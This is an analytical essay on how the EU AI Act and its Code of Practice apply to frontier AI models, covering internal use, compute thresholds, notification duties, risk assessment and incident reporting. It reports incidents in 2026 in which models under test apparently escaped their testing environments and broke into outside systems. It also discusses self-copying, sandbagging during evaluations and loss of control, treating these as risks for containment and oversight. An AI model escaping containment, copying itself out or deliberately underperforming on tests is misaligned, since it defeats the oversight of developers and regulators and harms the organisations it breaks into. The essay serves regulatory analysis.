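Recital 97 also exempts models that a provider uses in purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. Summarising staff meeting notes would probably qualify. Sorting job applications would not, because it affects the applicants' rights, and neither would running the software behind a paid service.

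This exemption gives some support to the case for coverage, because legislators would have had no reason to exempt some in-house use if such use never brought a model under the Act. The guidelines' example of a model used for internal processes makes most sense if it refers to the processes the exemption leaves out, which are those that are essential to a product or affect people's rights.

Using an internal model to build its successor is harder to classify. The company will sell the new model to third parties, but it could argue that its engineers could have built it without the old one. That argument weakens as the internal model does more of the work.

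The recital adds that general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could cause. This sentence directly follows the exemption for internal processes, so it seems to exclude the most capable models from that exemption. An advanced model used only to summarise meeting notes would then have to meet the obligations, even though an ordinary model doing the same job would be exempt.

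Developers can reasonably answer that no obligation is "relevant" until a provider places the model on the market, and that the recital later excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before that point. Taken literally, "always" would also cover a model that never leaves a Californian data centre and has no connection with Europe, but Article 2 does not allow the Act to apply that widely. The more cautious interpretation is that the sentence removes an exemption without extending the Act's territorial reach. On that view, the Californian developer whose engineers use the agent in Dublin could not rely on the exemption for internal processes, while a developer that does not use the model in the Union would not need it.

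### Incidents during testing in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed that models under test had gained access to outside organisations' systems (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. By then the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

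Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary on a minor news site, relays the two positions in the Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent escaped during development. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform affected by OpenAI's incident, as an example. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

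The official's position is known from a single Euronews report. Constantin (2026) covered the same dispute in *'AI must remain under human direction'* but noted that The Next Web had not independently verified that report.

Scannell's point about putting into service is persuasive, because Article 3(11) refers to supplying a system for its intended purpose, and a developer that loses control of an agent has not supplied it to anyone. The Commission's phrase about an impact on the market resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, but that definition is for identifying the risks a provider must assess, not for deciding which models the Act covers. Under Article 2(1)(a), harm in Europe is not enough to bring a model under the Act. The comparison with a virus has the same limitation. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation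 built around placing on the market and putting into service.

The Commission might also point out that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. A test that reaches a real company's computers has left the simulated environment. However, Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather reliable data, which describes a planned trial better than an accident. Even if the exemption did not apply, the Commission would still have to show that the model or system fell under Article 2(1).

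#### Whether the duty to assess risk covers testing

The Commission has a stronger argument for models that the Act already covers. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Pistillo separates this duty from the question of internal deployment. Even if in-house use alone never triggered the Act, the provider of a covered model could still have duties relating to the period before release.

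The Code of Practice applies the same principle. It refers to risks during development, before a model reaches the market, and signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. Testing a model's hacking abilities itself creates a risk, so the developer's assessment should include how well the developer contains the model. Scannell's statement that the Act does not apply to testing is therefore too broad for models that the developer has placed on the EU market.

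The same reasoning does not work for a model that the developer never places on the market. When an incident happens, nobody may know whether the model will be released in Europe. If the developer then abandons it or keeps it out of the EU, the AI Office loses its clearest basis for examining what went wrong. A serious incident could give a developer a legal reason to withhold the model from Europe, even if it kept using the model in-house elsewhere.

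The Commission seems to think that some testing incidents already fall under the Act. Soares reports that it acknowledged OpenAI's failure to submit a required report about another escape during testing, in May 2026. No court has confirmed that interpretation. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies told the Commission about the summer incidents before the public learned of them, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a company can cooperate without accepting that it had to.

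#### Other models on the EU market

The Act's duties apply to each model separately, so selling one model in Europe does not bring a developer's other models under the Act. Released models can still matter when an incident also involves an unreleased one. The agents in the OpenAI incident, for example, ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). If OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, its duties for that model continued during further tests, and the AI Office could examine the model's part in the incident without having to settle whether the Act covers internal deployment.

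The unreleased model is the harder case and was probably the more important one. OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), attributes the broadest confirmed role in the incident to an "internal-only research model". To rely on Article 2(6), OpenAI would have to show that it had developed and used the model solely for scientific research, so calling it a research model is not enough. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

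That model could come under the Act in two ways, and its escape would not strengthen the case for either. First, if OpenAI had developed it from the same large pre-training run as a model already sold in Europe, the Commission's guidelines would treat both as one model, and the duties would cover the internal version too. Second, if OpenAI's staff in the EU had used the internal model in a working system before the incident, the Commission could rely on recital 97 to argue that the model was already on the market when the test went wrong.

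Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the July incident under the Act but that future incidents may not be reportable. The AI Office would have its weakest case if a later incident involved only an unreleased model that came from a new pre-training run and had never been used by anyone in the EU, though such an incident could do just as much damage to European companies.

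## Classifying a model and notifying the AI Office during training

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk only for general-purpose models in its systemic-risk class. Developers often know before training starts that a model will fall into this class, and they must then notify the European Commission. This notice is the earliest formal contact with the AI Office that the Act requires.

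### The two routes in Article 51

Article 51, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, sets out two ways for a general-purpose model to enter the class. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The classification takes effect as soon as the model meets this condition, without an official decision.

A model trained with less compute could also match the most advanced models, and Article 51 mentions benchmarks and other technical tools for measuring this. But for now, the first route depends on compute. The European Commission says on its AI Act help pages it does not expect providers of models below 10²⁵ FLOP to notify it or meet the extra duties, unless it has designated the model.

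The second route is designation by the Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It can designate a general-purpose model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's types of input and output, its autonomy and the tools it can use. A less capable model could therefore qualify if a very large number of people rely on it. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

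According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published in early August, the panel has 60 members and had "recently" met for the first time. The panel was therefore probably not ready to issue alerts when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, although the Commission could have acted without an alert.

Designating an unreleased model would also be legally doubtful. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models still in research or development, so a developer could argue that the Commission could not designate its model yet.

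### A worked example

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple formula for estimating the training compute of some large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the trained numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The factor of 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. It overstates the compute for models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

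Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Each token requires about 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP, so the model crosses the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, or 28% of the way through training.

The guidelines' other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If the developer used 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its calculations, training would take about 42 days and the model would cross the threshold after about 12 days.

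The developer cannot wait until then to notify. It has to reserve the chips in advance, so the Commission expects it to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. If it finished the estimate on the day training started, its notice would be due two weeks later, with four weeks of training left and possibly months until release. An earlier estimate would bring the deadline forward, possibly to before training starts.

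The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%. In this example the margin makes no difference, because even the lowest possible total is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But an estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could correspond to a true total just above the threshold. Later training also adds to the total and could move a model into the systemic-risk class after its release, so the Commission expects providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

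Providers must generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes computation used to generate synthetic training data that is not public, even if the provider later discards some of the data. Safety tests do not count, nor do experiments that only add to the staff's knowledge.

### The procedure in Article 52

The Digital Omnibus did not change the procedure, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page shows. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or the provider learns that it will. If the provider fails to do so, the Commission can designate the model anyway and may impose a fine. In that case, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the condition.

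Another company that modifies a systemic-risk model heavily enough to become its provider must also notify the AI Office. For the model in the example, the modification would generally have to use more than 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

With its notice, a provider can submit arguments that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, but it bears the burden of proof. Since training may not have finished, the provider can use forecast benchmark results as well as actual ones. The European Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools.

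The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. That standard rises as models improve, so a provider whose model only just exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP should find it easier to rebut the presumption each year. A provider cannot avoid classification by adding safeguards, such as training the model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, because the Commission treats them as ways to reduce a risk that the model still presents.

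The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments and gives its reasons. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the extra duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially or the original information proves seriously wrong. The Commission can also still designate the model later.

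A provider whose model the European Commission has designated under the Annex XIII criteria can request reassessment after six months. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives no such right to providers whose models were classified because they met the compute threshold, but the Commission says it may consider new information they submit after notifying it.

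### Developers with no plans to sell in the EU

The duty to notify in Article 52 must cover at least some developers that have not yet released their models. The article places the duty on the "relevant provider", and a developer becomes a provider only by placing a model on the EU market. Read literally, this means no developer would have to notify the Commission about a new model during training. There would then be little purpose in requiring providers to give notice once they know that a model will cross the threshold.

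In its guidelines, the European Commission expected providers to give notice of models that were in training or planned when the rules took effect in August 2025, if they were training them "with a view to placing" them on the market. Under Recital 112, the notice is similarly meant to help the AI Office anticipate which systemic-risk models will reach the market. A developer that genuinely intends to keep a model out of the EU therefore has a good argument that it does not have to notify the AI Office.

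The Commission sometimes describes the duty more broadly. Its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, without mentioning where they plan to sell it. But this sentence also refers to "providers", so it is weak support for a duty on every developer in the world.

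Many developers will not have decided where to sell a model when they start training it. The Act does not specify when the two-week notification period begins for a company that trains a model in the spring and chooses its markets in the autumn. The period probably begins, at the latest, when the company decides to enter the EU market. By then the model could have been in use elsewhere for months. The AI Office would struggle to prove that the company had decided earlier, although a developer that normally sells its models in Europe could not easily claim that it had not planned to sell the next one there.

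Product names don't reliably show whether a company must notify the AI Office. Versions from the same pre-training run count as one model, so a company can announce a "new" model that an earlier notification already covers. The European Commission acknowledges that telling whether a release is a new model may require non-public technical details.

### What a notice contains and what is public

A notice about a model above the compute threshold contains little information. Under the guidelines, the provider should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how it calculated the figure. If it accepts the classification, it does not have to include test results, a release date or a list of the countries where it will offer the model, or say whether its staff already use the model. The AI Office learns more from a provider that contests the classification,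 because that provider has to submit evidence about the model's capabilities. A signatory of the Code of Practice gives a detailed account of the risks later, in its Model Report.

The notice is useful mainly because it comes early. In the worked example, the AI Office could start asking questions while the developer was still training the model. But the notice does not give the Office access to the model, and the Office could not have learned from a compute figure that a model like Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws.

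The Commission has disclosed almost nothing about the notices it has received. On its enforcement powers page, it says that the AI Office has "received information" from providers since August 2025 and held technical discussions with them about compliance, but it gives no names or numbers. By early October 2026 the Commission did not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires, or to have announced any designation. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission also did not name the recipients of its first formal requests for information in August. Developers may well have notified the AI Office of their models, but outsiders cannot check whether it knows about a particular one.

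The threshold also appears unchanged. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission's help pages still listed 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2026, and no later revision is publicly known. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research service, coordinated six expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds.

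### Is compute a good measure of risk?

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but uses it because providers can estimate it fairly easily and one number reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data. A developer can also calculate compute before training, which makes early notice possible. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full capabilities better only after its release. A threshold based solely on measured capabilities would often be met too late to warn the AI Office during training.

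In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that a compute threshold can miss smaller AI systems that critical infrastructure depends on and include large models that few institutions use. They add that advances in reinforcement learning and more efficient training have weakened the link between compute and capability.

The rules for counting compute leave another gap. In distillation, a developer uses a large "parent" model to train a smaller one, and the compute used to train the parent does not count towards the smaller model's total. For example, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generated 2 trillion of those tokens, generating them would add roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total would be only about half the threshold,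 even though the parent model is well above it.

Hacker and colleagues also object to the definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They point out that less advanced models can also produce large-scale manipulation, discrimination and false output. The Act has separate rules for some harmful uses of AI systems, but they do not require the developer of a less advanced model to assess its risks to society as a whole.

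The Act addresses many of these problems through designation. The Commission could designate the distilled model if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, or a smaller model if its reach gave it an equivalent impact. Hacker and colleagues counter that the Annex XIII criteria remain tied to a definition focused on the most advanced models. The Commission also has to know about a model to designate it, and developers of models below the threshold do not have to notify the Commission.

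#### The biology model ESM3

Designation may not work at all for specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that EvolutionaryScale built for designing proteins. The models take partial information about a protein's sequence, structure or function and predict the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but the company offers the two larger versions only through an API.

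Qureshi and colleagues compared ESM3's abilities with the seven steps of a biological attack and concluded that the model could make four of them easier, including designing a pathogen and turning it into a weapon. They based these judgements on ESM3's documentation and did not test them in experiments. They also cite researchers who think current biological AI tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk.

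The Commission can designate a model only if it is general-purpose, and ESM3 may not qualify. It produces proteins, while the guidelines' indicative criterion covers models that generate language, images or video. The guidelines also list a model trained specifically for "physical systems" as an example of one outside the rules. On the other hand, recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision, should count as general. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, which suggests that legislators had models like ESM3 in mind.

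The open version's training compute does not bring it under the Act either. The paper lists a total of 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the open version, but the Commission's formula gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ from the parameters and tokens the paper reports. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, and is still only about a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. The open version seems to fall below the 10²³ FLOP in the indicative criterion for general-purpose models.

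Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They are probably right about current practice, but they understate the room the guidelines leave for classifying ESM3 as general-purpose. In exceptional cases, a model that fails the indicative criterion can still count as general-purpose if it displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission could argue that predicting a protein's structure, generating new sequences and identifying functions are distinct tasks, though EvolutionaryScale could reply that they all belong to one narrow field.

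The Commission could settle its own position by revising the guidelines to cover models that perform many tasks within one scientific field. Qureshi and colleagues also propose amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The amendment would give the Commission a firmer legal basis, but Parliament and the Council would have to agree to it.

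## What developers must do before and after release

Articles 53 and 54 of the AI Act apply to providers of general-purpose models of any size, and Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The articles are short and set almost no deadlines. Most of the dates and details about what the AI Office receives come from the July 2025 Code of Practice.

### The duties in Articles 53 to 55

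Of the four basic duties in Article 53, only the summary of training content results in a public document. The European Commission's *Article 53* page shows that the provider keeps the technical documentation, including test results, and gives it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The copyright policy must cover how the provider identifies and respects rights holders' objections to data mining.

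Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing a model on the market, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes. This gives the AI Office a contact inside the EU.

Under *Article 55*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model cause harm;
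- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, releasing or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The article does not require the provider to send the AI Office its risk assessment before release. It also does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is acceptable.

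Providers can use the Code to show that they meet these duties until a harmonised standard, a European technical standard requested by the Commission, replaces it. Under Article 55, regulators presume compliance only for providers that follow a harmonised standard, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the Code's signatories have this "presumption of conformity". The Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

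### The Code's timetable

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an American signatory starts training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. The company notifies the Commission on 15 March and plans to release the model in the EU on 1 September. This is its first model in the systemic-risk class.

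| Stage | Step | Deadline in the Code | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before EU release | Confirm the safety framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | 12 April 2027 |
| Before EU release | Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after confirming it | 19 April 2027 |
| Before EU release | Complete the full risk assessment, including external testing | Before release | 1 September 2027 |
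| At EU release | Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | 1 or 22 September 2027 |
| After EU release | Update the Model Report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions | 1 March 2028 |
| After EU release | Reassess the framework | At least every 12 months | 1 September 2028 |
| After EU release | Report a serious incident | Two to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | Depends on the incident |

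Training this model takes about 42 days, so the framework is due on roughly the day the main training run ends. The Model Report is due almost five months later.

### From the framework to the release decision

The framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across all its models. It must specify when the company will test a model during development, who is responsible for each risk, and which safeguards it would need at each level of danger. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level reached by its existing models. It can give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office could therefore learn in April that the company expects a much more dangerous model by the summer.

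#### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks. It must consider examples that include major accidents, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. For example, a criminal group might use the model to find unknown flaws in hospital software.

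#### Testing the model

The company then tests whether the model makes those scenarios more likely. Its testers must use the model at least as skilfully as the attackers in the scenario could. If criminals could connect the model to hacking tools and let it run for days, testing it on single questions would not be enough. The testers must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its real ability. Where appropriate, they receive a version with as few safeguards as possible, because a model that refuses to attack a computer may still be able to do it.

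Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. The text gives this figure as an example, and a company can use a shorter period if it can justify one. The company then combines the evaluation results with other evidence, such as past incidents and expert interviews, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can express the estimate as a range in euros or a label such as "moderate".

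#### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The company sets its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and refer to what the model can do. For cyberattacks, one tier might cover models that find known types of flaw, and the next might cover models that break into well-defended networks without human help. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The company must explain why its tiers keep risk acceptable, and it must add a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail.

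If the company finds the risk unacceptable, or expects it to become unacceptable soon, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It may also have to restrict, postpone or withdraw the release.

The same rule applies when the company uses the model internally, but the Code requires the full assessment only before EU release and after certain later changes. During development, lighter and often automated tests are enough. If the company in the example gave the model to its engineers in May, it could base that decision on these lighter tests and would not have to send the AI Office the results at the time.

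#### External testing

Qualified evaluators independent of the company must also test the model before release. One of the Code's two exceptions to this rule covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions. To use it, the company must not foresee a materially different way for the harm to occur, and the new model generally must not score higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks. A company could rarely use this exception for a model that is much better at hacking than its predecessors.

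The other exception applies if the company searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The company can then go ahead without external testing, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as thin, so companies may well need this exception.

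The company chooses the evaluator and explains its choice in the Model Report. The evaluator does not have to be European or a public body. An American company can therefore meet the commitment by using an American evaluator, without any European authority seeing the model.

#### Security

The company must protect the model throughout its lifecycle, including before release, and define which attackers its security is meant to stop. At a minimum, these include malicious employees and a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. That group does not include foreign intelligence services, but a company that expects them to attack must add them to the attackers it aims to stop.

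The protective measures include a register of every device that stores the model, encryption, and a check, at least every six months, of who has access. The model also counts as a possible insider threat, so the company must isolate it in sandboxes (closed computing environments) to reduce the risk that it copies itself to outside systems. The company can phase in the measures as the model becomes more capable, and can replace most of them with others that achieve the same goal.

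### What the AI Office receives at release

The Model Report is the first document in which the AI Office sees a detailed case for releasing the model. It contains:

- a description of the model, its training and its intended behaviour;
- the results of all relevant evaluations and how the company scored them;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
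- the safeguards and their known limitations;
- available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers;
- the reasons for proceeding, and the conditions under which they would no longer hold.

The company may remove passages from the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. For an American developer, that exception could matter most for tests of a model's hacking and weapons capabilities.

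In the Model Report, the company must also describe how it used the model before release, including to build or evaluate other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the following six months. It must also outline how its more advanced models may differ from its current ones. A report on a released model can therefore give the AI Office a first indication, in general terms only, of what an unreleased one may be like.

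#### Whether any step amounts to approval

None of these steps amounts to approval. The Code sets no waiting period after the AI Office receives a document, and the Office does not have to reply before the company releases the model. The framework must describe whether and how government input affects the company's decisions. A company could meet that requirement by stating that it has no process for using such input.

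On 31 August, the day before release in the example, the AI Office would have the compute estimate from March and the framework from April. It might also have information that it had requested or that the company had volunteered. But the company would not yet have to give the Office any test results for the model. The Office could ask questions or express concern, but it could not use the Code to postpone the release. The Commission's formal powers over models come from the Act and do not depend on the Code's timetable.

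The Office's opinion of a company can affect the timing of a release in one way. If the Model Report is late, the company can release the model with an interim report, which must contain the reasons for proceeding and any development that changes the wider risks. The full report may follow up to 15 business days later, but only if the Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. Otherwise, the company must deliver the full report by release, and may have to delay the launch if the report is not ready. Once the Office has a complete report, it cannot refuse a release because it doubts the company's good faith.

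If the Commission does not respond to a company's report, the company still has not received clearance. The Commission can decide later that the assessment was inadequate.

### Monitoring and updates after release

After release, the company must look for signs that its assessment was wrong, for example by collecting user feedback, watching for misuse or paying people who report flaws. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are similarly safe to an earlier model, or safer, are exempt from this requirement. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

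A company must update its Model Report if something undermines the case for releasing the model. Examples include new tools, a change in how customers use the model, or a near miss (an event that could have become a serious incident). Before offering a more capable version, the company must complete a new assessment and update the report. The AI Office receives the update within five business days after the company approves it internally, so the new version may already be available in Europe when the Office sees the assessment.

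The six-monthly update applies only to the company's most capable models on the market. A company can skip it if the model has not changed, if it will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for each identified risk.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The Code gives the AI Office more evidence for judging these claims, but most outsiders still depend on the developer's summary.

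### Reporting serious incidents

The deadline for an initial report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape from secure storage | Five days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

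The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, rather than when the incident happens. A company that takes three weeks to discover that its model broke into a hospital network still has five days to report the breach. The company must also report a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm, without waiting for proof. Samwald and colleagues allow exceptions to the deadlines in exceptional circumstances, but don't define those circumstances.

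The initial report describes the harm, the events that led to it, the model's role and the company's response. Until the company resolves the incident, it must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. National authorities receive the reports where applicable. Companies must keep their incident records for at least five years.

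The duty to track and report incidents covers the whole model lifecycle, including development before release. The deadline for reporting a break-in during testing, like the one at Hugging Face, would be five days. But the signatory has this duty under the Act only if the Act covers the model involved.

### Restricted release as a safety measure

The Code lists staged access among its examples of safety measures. A company can limit API access to vetted users, expand access gradually as monitoring results come in, or not offer the model for download at first. In the example, the company might find in August that its model is too dangerous for general sale. It could give the model to 50 security teams, let them fix their software, and admit other customers once the risk had fallen.

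According to a law firm article on Mondaq, Anthropic appeared to be doing exactly what the guidance on systemic risk suggests when it restricted Mythos to vetted partners. The article predicts that other developers will also delay general access to their most advanced models, which would make AI development less open but might be necessary to limit serious risks.

The comparison is fair for the safety measure. However, if all the users are outside the EU and the model has not otherwise entered the EU market, the Code does not yet require a Model Report. The company can therefore follow the Code's safety advice in its restricted release and still leave the AI Office without any test results.

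The Code recommends selecting users who are unlikely to misuse the model, but does not recommend selecting them by country. A hospital security team in Lyon could meet the same conditions as one in Boston. Europeans miss out on early access when a company chooses all its first users elsewhere, which it may do for reasons unrelated to safety.

Giving one European company access for ordinary use would probably count as placing the model on the EU market, so the developer would need to finish the full assessment and submit a Model Report. This gives a developer in a hurry a reason to start with American partners and add Europeans later. The Commission could reduce this incentive by accepting a shorter assessment for releases to small, vetted groups in the EU. The Code already requires assessments to be proportionate to the risk, but it has no separate procedure for restricted releases.

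### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories in September 2026:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, LINAGORA, Pleias, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
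| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

The list of signatories has become shorter since Euronews (2025) reported about 26 companies among the first to sign. Many of the remaining companies do not appear to build models in the systemic-risk class, and the European Commission says that the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers that do. Meta is the most important of those providers missing from the list. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing, but that alone does not show that they refused to sign.

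Meta refused to sign the Code because it believed the Code would hold back innovation, and it described Europe as "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign only that chapter. According to Outlook Business (2025), xAI chose this because it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. xAI has made the same safety commitments as the full signatories, but must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

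A company that has not signed the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Act does not define. Meta could, for example, use its own risk tiers and tests, then explain how they satisfy Article 55. Comparing its measures with the Code would probably be the easiest way to show compliance, because the Commission and the AI Board have already found the Code adequate.

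Non-signatories must report serious incidents without undue delay, but they are not bound by the Code's deadlines of two or five days and do not have to submit a Model Report by release. The AI Office may therefore have little more than a compute estimate when such a company releases a model, unless it requests documents. Christoph argues that visibly making more demands of non-signatories, as the Commission's guidelines envisage, would encourage others to sign. It would also take up the AI Office's limited staff time, because the Office would have to work out how each company's own method compares with the Code.

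### Do developers set their own tests?

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still define much of what safety means. She says the Code specifies when they must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so they can present judgements about acceptable risk as if they were technical facts. She accepts that the Code requires companies to justify their risk tiers, but objects that it does not define an adequate justification.

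In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) raise the related concern that wide discretion for providers and industry involvement in setting standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. They also credit the Code with extensive measures against misuse, which receives relatively little attention in the Act itself.

The Code restricts the developer's choice of tests. A company must test for all four required risks, with tools at least as good as those likely attackers have. External evaluators must normally test the model too, and the company must give the AI Office the results and its reasons for proceeding. But the Code does not set the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Two companies could get the same result on a hacking test and make opposite decisions, and both could comply if they justified their risk tiers well enough. Martino Lena similarly argues that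 external experts still judge a model against standards set by its developer.

Her three examples support the criticism to different degrees. In the first, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities and counted the model's refusals as successes. This assumes the model could have performed the tasks it refused, so the tests may overstate its abilities but are less likely to miss a dangerous capability. She says OpenAI did not have to identify this as a value judgement. Under the Code, however, the company must explain in its Model Report how it scored its evaluations, so the AI Office should at least learn about the choice.

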